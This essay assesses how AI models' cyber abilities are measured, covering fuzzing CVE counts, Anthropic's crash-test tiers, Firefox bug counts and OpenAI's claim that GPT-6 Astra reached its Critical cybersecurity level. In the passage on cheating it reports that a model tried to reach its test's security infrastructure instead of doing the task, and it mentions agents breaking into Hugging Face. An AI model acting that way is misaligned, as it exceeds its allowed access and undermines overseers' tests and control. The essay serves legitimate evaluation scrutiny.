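Fuzzing researchers ran into this problem before anyone used language models to hunt for bugs. Many supported a new fuzzer by listing the CVEs assigned to bugs it had found. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and found that the search for real-world vulnerabilities had led researchers to request and receive "CVEs of questionable quality". The team also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and couldn't fully support any of them.

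Part of the problem was that each paper chose its own targets, so a CVE count from one paper could not be compared directly with a count from another. The 150 papers tested 753 different programs, 76% of which appeared in only one paper, and 61% of the papers used no standard benchmark. Schloegel and colleagues endorse guidelines that ask researchers to run the new fuzzer and an established one on the same programs, including some with known bugs, and to repeat the runs often enough to rule out luck.

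Anthropic's crash test meets some of these conditions. It has five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a full hijack of the program (tier 5). Every model starts from the same roughly 7,000 entry points, which come from about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | 150–175 | about 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
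| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 across tiers 1 and 2 | | a handful across tiers 3 and 4 | | 10 |

The count of 595 is hard to interpret on its own. Some crashes may be caused by errors in the harness, since Sheng and colleagues found mistakes in 53 of the 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses they audited. Others may be unreachable from any real product or useless to an attacker. But these problems should affect the models in roughly the same way, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the totals. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as each older model. It also achieved ten full hijacks, while the older models achieved none.

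Mythos Preview achieved all ten hijacks, which is unlikely to be luck even with one run per entry point. If it and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to achieve each one, Mythos Preview would have achieved all ten in about one in a thousand such tests. But the test can't show whether the hijacks would work in shipped products with all their defences on.

A fixed test stops being informative when models reach its maximum score, when they have seen the answers in training, or when they cheat. Mythos 5.1 is already close to the maximum on Anthropic's Firefox test, succeeding in 98% of trials. Cheating is also a practical worry. In tests that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task in 56% of runs. OpenAI had switched off the model's production safeguards for these runs and chosen tasks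 that were extremely hard or impossible.

### Finding bugs, building exploits and breaking in

Counts of validated findings are most directly evidence of a model's ability to find bugs, and that evidence is strong. For example, the cgif library assumed that compressing an image would never make it larger, which is nearly always true. Opus 4.6 worked out a sequence of image data that would break this assumption, which fuzzers struggle to do because they would have to hit on the sequence by chance. Anthropic's update also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla judged both sets, which removes one source of error, but it may have searched harder the second time.

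The number of bugs a model finds is a poor guide to whether it can exploit them. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws that Anthropic rated high severity, but in the same period its success rate at writing exploits without help was close to zero. The relevant evidence for exploit building comes from tests that start with a known flaw and check for control of the program, such as ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test, and from exploits for new flaws, such as the FreeBSD attack. Even Mythos Preview couldn't build a working exploit from a flaw it found in a program that runs virtual machines, although the flaw would let a malicious virtual machine write to the host's memory.

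Breaking into a defended organisation takes skills beyond finding flaws, such as finding a way in, moving between machines and avoiding notice. A model could produce thousands of findings without having any of these skills, or could get in with a stolen password and no new flaw. XBOW's record is relevant because its agent attacked live websites, behind whatever filters the owners had installed, and some of its findings let an attacker run code on a server. But the agent only had to demonstrate each flaw to the owner, not use it to steal data. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks test whole attacks, though usually without defenders. The July break-ins at real organisations involved none of the findings in the headline counts.

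### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has had to base a decision on this kind of evidence. Under its Preparedness Framework, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

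In August, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level. Neither condition includes the number of bugs a model can find, and OpenAI didn't offer a count of findings as evidence.

OpenAI offered benchmark results and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had exploited about half of the bugs to run code a few months earlier. But those bugs were public, and Astra might have seen the solutions in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public more recently. It reports that Astra succeeded in running code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. During this test, Astra also found two previously unreported V8 flaws and used them in an exploit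 chain that it could not have memorized.

The expert-led tests are closest to the first condition. Astra chained previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an exploit that escaped the process sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several new flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control. Anthropic's Firefox test and ExploitBench both left out the browser's process sandbox, so a complete escape is better evidence than a perfect score on either.

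The evidence still doesn't meet the definition as worded. The definition requires "many" systems, but OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, both unnamed, plus the V8 flaws. It doesn't report how many attempts the chains took or how much the experts contributed. Its paraphrase of the condition, "without a person guiding each step", allows some human help, while the definition allows none. The announcement gives almost no support for the second condition because it includes no example of a complete attack on an organisation.

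OpenAI may have more evidence than it published, and applying the label early makes sense for a safety threshold. If Astra falls slightly short of the Critical level, some customers wait unnecessarily for access. If OpenAI had waited to document exploits in many systems, it might have released the model with weaker safeguards to people who would use it for such attacks. But the label would then reflect a cautious reading of a few strong results, and others shouldn't cite it as a measurement showing that Astra can break into most hardened systems.
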